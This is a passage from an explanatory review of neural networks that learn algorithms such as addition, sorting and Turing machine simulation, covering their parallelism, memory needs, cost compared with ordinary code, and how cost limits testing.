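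A controller that runs on its own has to go step by step. It reads its next symbol from the cell it moves to, and it may have written that symbol earlier in the run. Its next input isn't known until it chooses an action, so the inputs can't be given to a scan in advance. The sorting controllers have the same limitation, because each swap changes what they read next.

One way around this is to restrict what the actions can depend on. Faria and Candido Junior (2026), in *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines*, changed the Neural Turing Machine so that its heads' movements depend only on the current input, not on anything read from memory. A head's position is then the sum of its moves so far, which a scan can compute. They also removed the ability to find a memory cell by its content. The new version ran up to ten times as fast as the standard one and still solved all their test problems perfectly,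 including at lengths beyond those in training. Generating an answer symbol by symbol remains sequential, though, because each symbol becomes part of the next input.

For some problems, no redesign is likely to help. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, call a problem *inherently serial* if no network of manageable size can solve it with a number of layers that grows only as a power of log n. Simulating an arbitrary Turing machine is inherently serial if a widely held but unproven assumption in complexity theory is true. The universal controller performs this simulation, so it probably has no general shortcut. Liu and colleagues stress that this limit concerns the hardest cases, and many particular programs can still run in parallel.

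Addition can be done in parallel. Each column either produces a carry, stops one or passes one on, and a parallel scan can combine these effects. For a 5,000-digit sum, the scan would find all the carries in 13 rounds each way. Pert and colleagues' log-depth networks use the same principle. The adding controller takes 50 million steps only because it learned a slow procedure from its expert.

### Memory

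Parallel processing also needs more memory, because a scan over an entire run has to hold one matrix per step. For the longest decimal multiplication test, this would take about 700 gigabytes, and the GPUs that Papazov and colleagues used had 32 or 40 gigabytes. So they divided each run into chunks of 8,192 steps and passed the state from one chunk to the next. The matrices for one chunk take less than 400 megabytes. The longest addition run has 6,113 chunks, which the computer has to process in order.

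The Neural GPU needs far more memory in training than in use. Training has to keep the grid from every step to trace errors back, so memory grows with n². Price and colleagues found that a network with 128 numbers per cell did not fit in their GPU's 12 gigabytes of memory. They moved intermediate results to the computer's main memory and trained on fewer examples at a time.

Memory may also have stopped the original tests near 2,000 bits, although Kaiser and Sutskever mention only "technical limits of our implementation". One grid at that length takes 1.5 megabytes, so storing the grid after each of the 8,002 updates would take 12 gigabytes. A test can discard old grids, so a different implementation could have gone further, until the quadratic growth in computation became the limit.

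Recurrent networks and state space models avoid this problem at inference because their state has a fixed size. Even a controller with an external grid needs little memory, since two 5,000-digit numbers fill only about 10,000 cells.

### Compared with ordinary code

An ordinary sorting program compares two numbers with a single processor instruction, while the fixed-view controller needs about 40,000 multiplications to choose each action. The gap is even wider for addition. A 5,000-digit number in binary fills 260 words of 64 bits, and a processor can add two words and a carry in one instruction, so adding two such numbers takes about 260 addition instructions. The decimal adding controller needs 34 billion multiplications for the same sum.

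A learned program can make up for slower steps by taking fewer of them, but the savings so far are small. At 100,000 elements, the learned quick sort takes 8% fewer steps than its teacher, a hand-written program. On any processor, it would be faster overall only if each of its steps took at most 9% longer than one of the teacher's. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the network is slower on current processors, and they hope future ones will include "Neural Logic Units" to run such networks quickly.

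Their knapsack controller has a wider margin because it matched depth-first search in a fifth of the steps. Each step could therefore take five times as much computation for the same total. However, a simple rule based on value per unit of weight would beat both.

Learning makes more sense if the network only has to discover the program and ordinary code can then run it. Papazov and colleagues extracted a table of rules from their binary addition controller, and each lookup in it replaces 220 multiplications. For decimal multiplication, the extracted machine had 1,282 transitions before the final merging of states, while the network uses about 13,500 multiplications per step. The table still takes as many steps as the network did, so it speeds up each step without shortening a slow procedure. Extraction would be most useful for a task where the network had found a better procedure than any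 known one, which has not happened with addition or sorting.

A learned program could also be worth the computation it takes if nobody can write the rule by hand, or if the data change and the program has to adapt. Li and colleagues suggest the second use but did not test it. When inputs arrive slowly, speed may hardly matter, because the computer only has to keep up with the sensors. Thornton and colleagues steered a wheeled robot with a larger version of their recurrent network, running on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small and cheap computer. It processed 50 readings a second, so two million steps would take 11 hours, and the work per step never grows. They still recommend conventional planning software wherever a map and a reliable estimate of the robot's position exist.

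### How cost sets the test limits

Papazov and colleagues tested addition up to 5,000 digits, multiplication up to 1,000 digits and the universal controller up to 500 symbols. These limits differ by up to a factor of ten, but the longest runs are closer in length, at about 50 million steps for addition and 15 million for each of the others. A full test of a decimal adding controller at 5,000 digits covers 110 pairs of numbers, or about 5.5 billion steps. This would take 39 days at the speed of the sorting test, so the parallel scan made such a limit practical.

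The faster the work grows with input size, the less a tester gains from extra computing time. With ten times the computing time, a tester can make the inputs ten times as long if the work is linear, but only 3.2 times as long if it is quadratic and 2.2 times if it is cubic. In the Tower of Hanoi, where each extra disk doubles the number of moves, ten times the computing time allows about three more disks.

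Testers also have to choose between longer inputs and more of them. A program that sorts 100 lists without error could still fail on up to 3% of lists. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 lists, and the learned quick sort would need 90 days to sort that many lists of 100,000 elements.

Extrapolation ratios for different tasks are therefore hard to compare. Measured in digits, the best FRANK networks reached a ratio of 100,000 on running sums, while the adding controllers reached about 1,670. But a running sum of two million digits takes two million steps, and the longest addition tested takes 50 million. By the formula above, the longest additions in training, with three digits per number, took about 70 steps. Measured in steps, the adding controllers' ratio is about 700,000.
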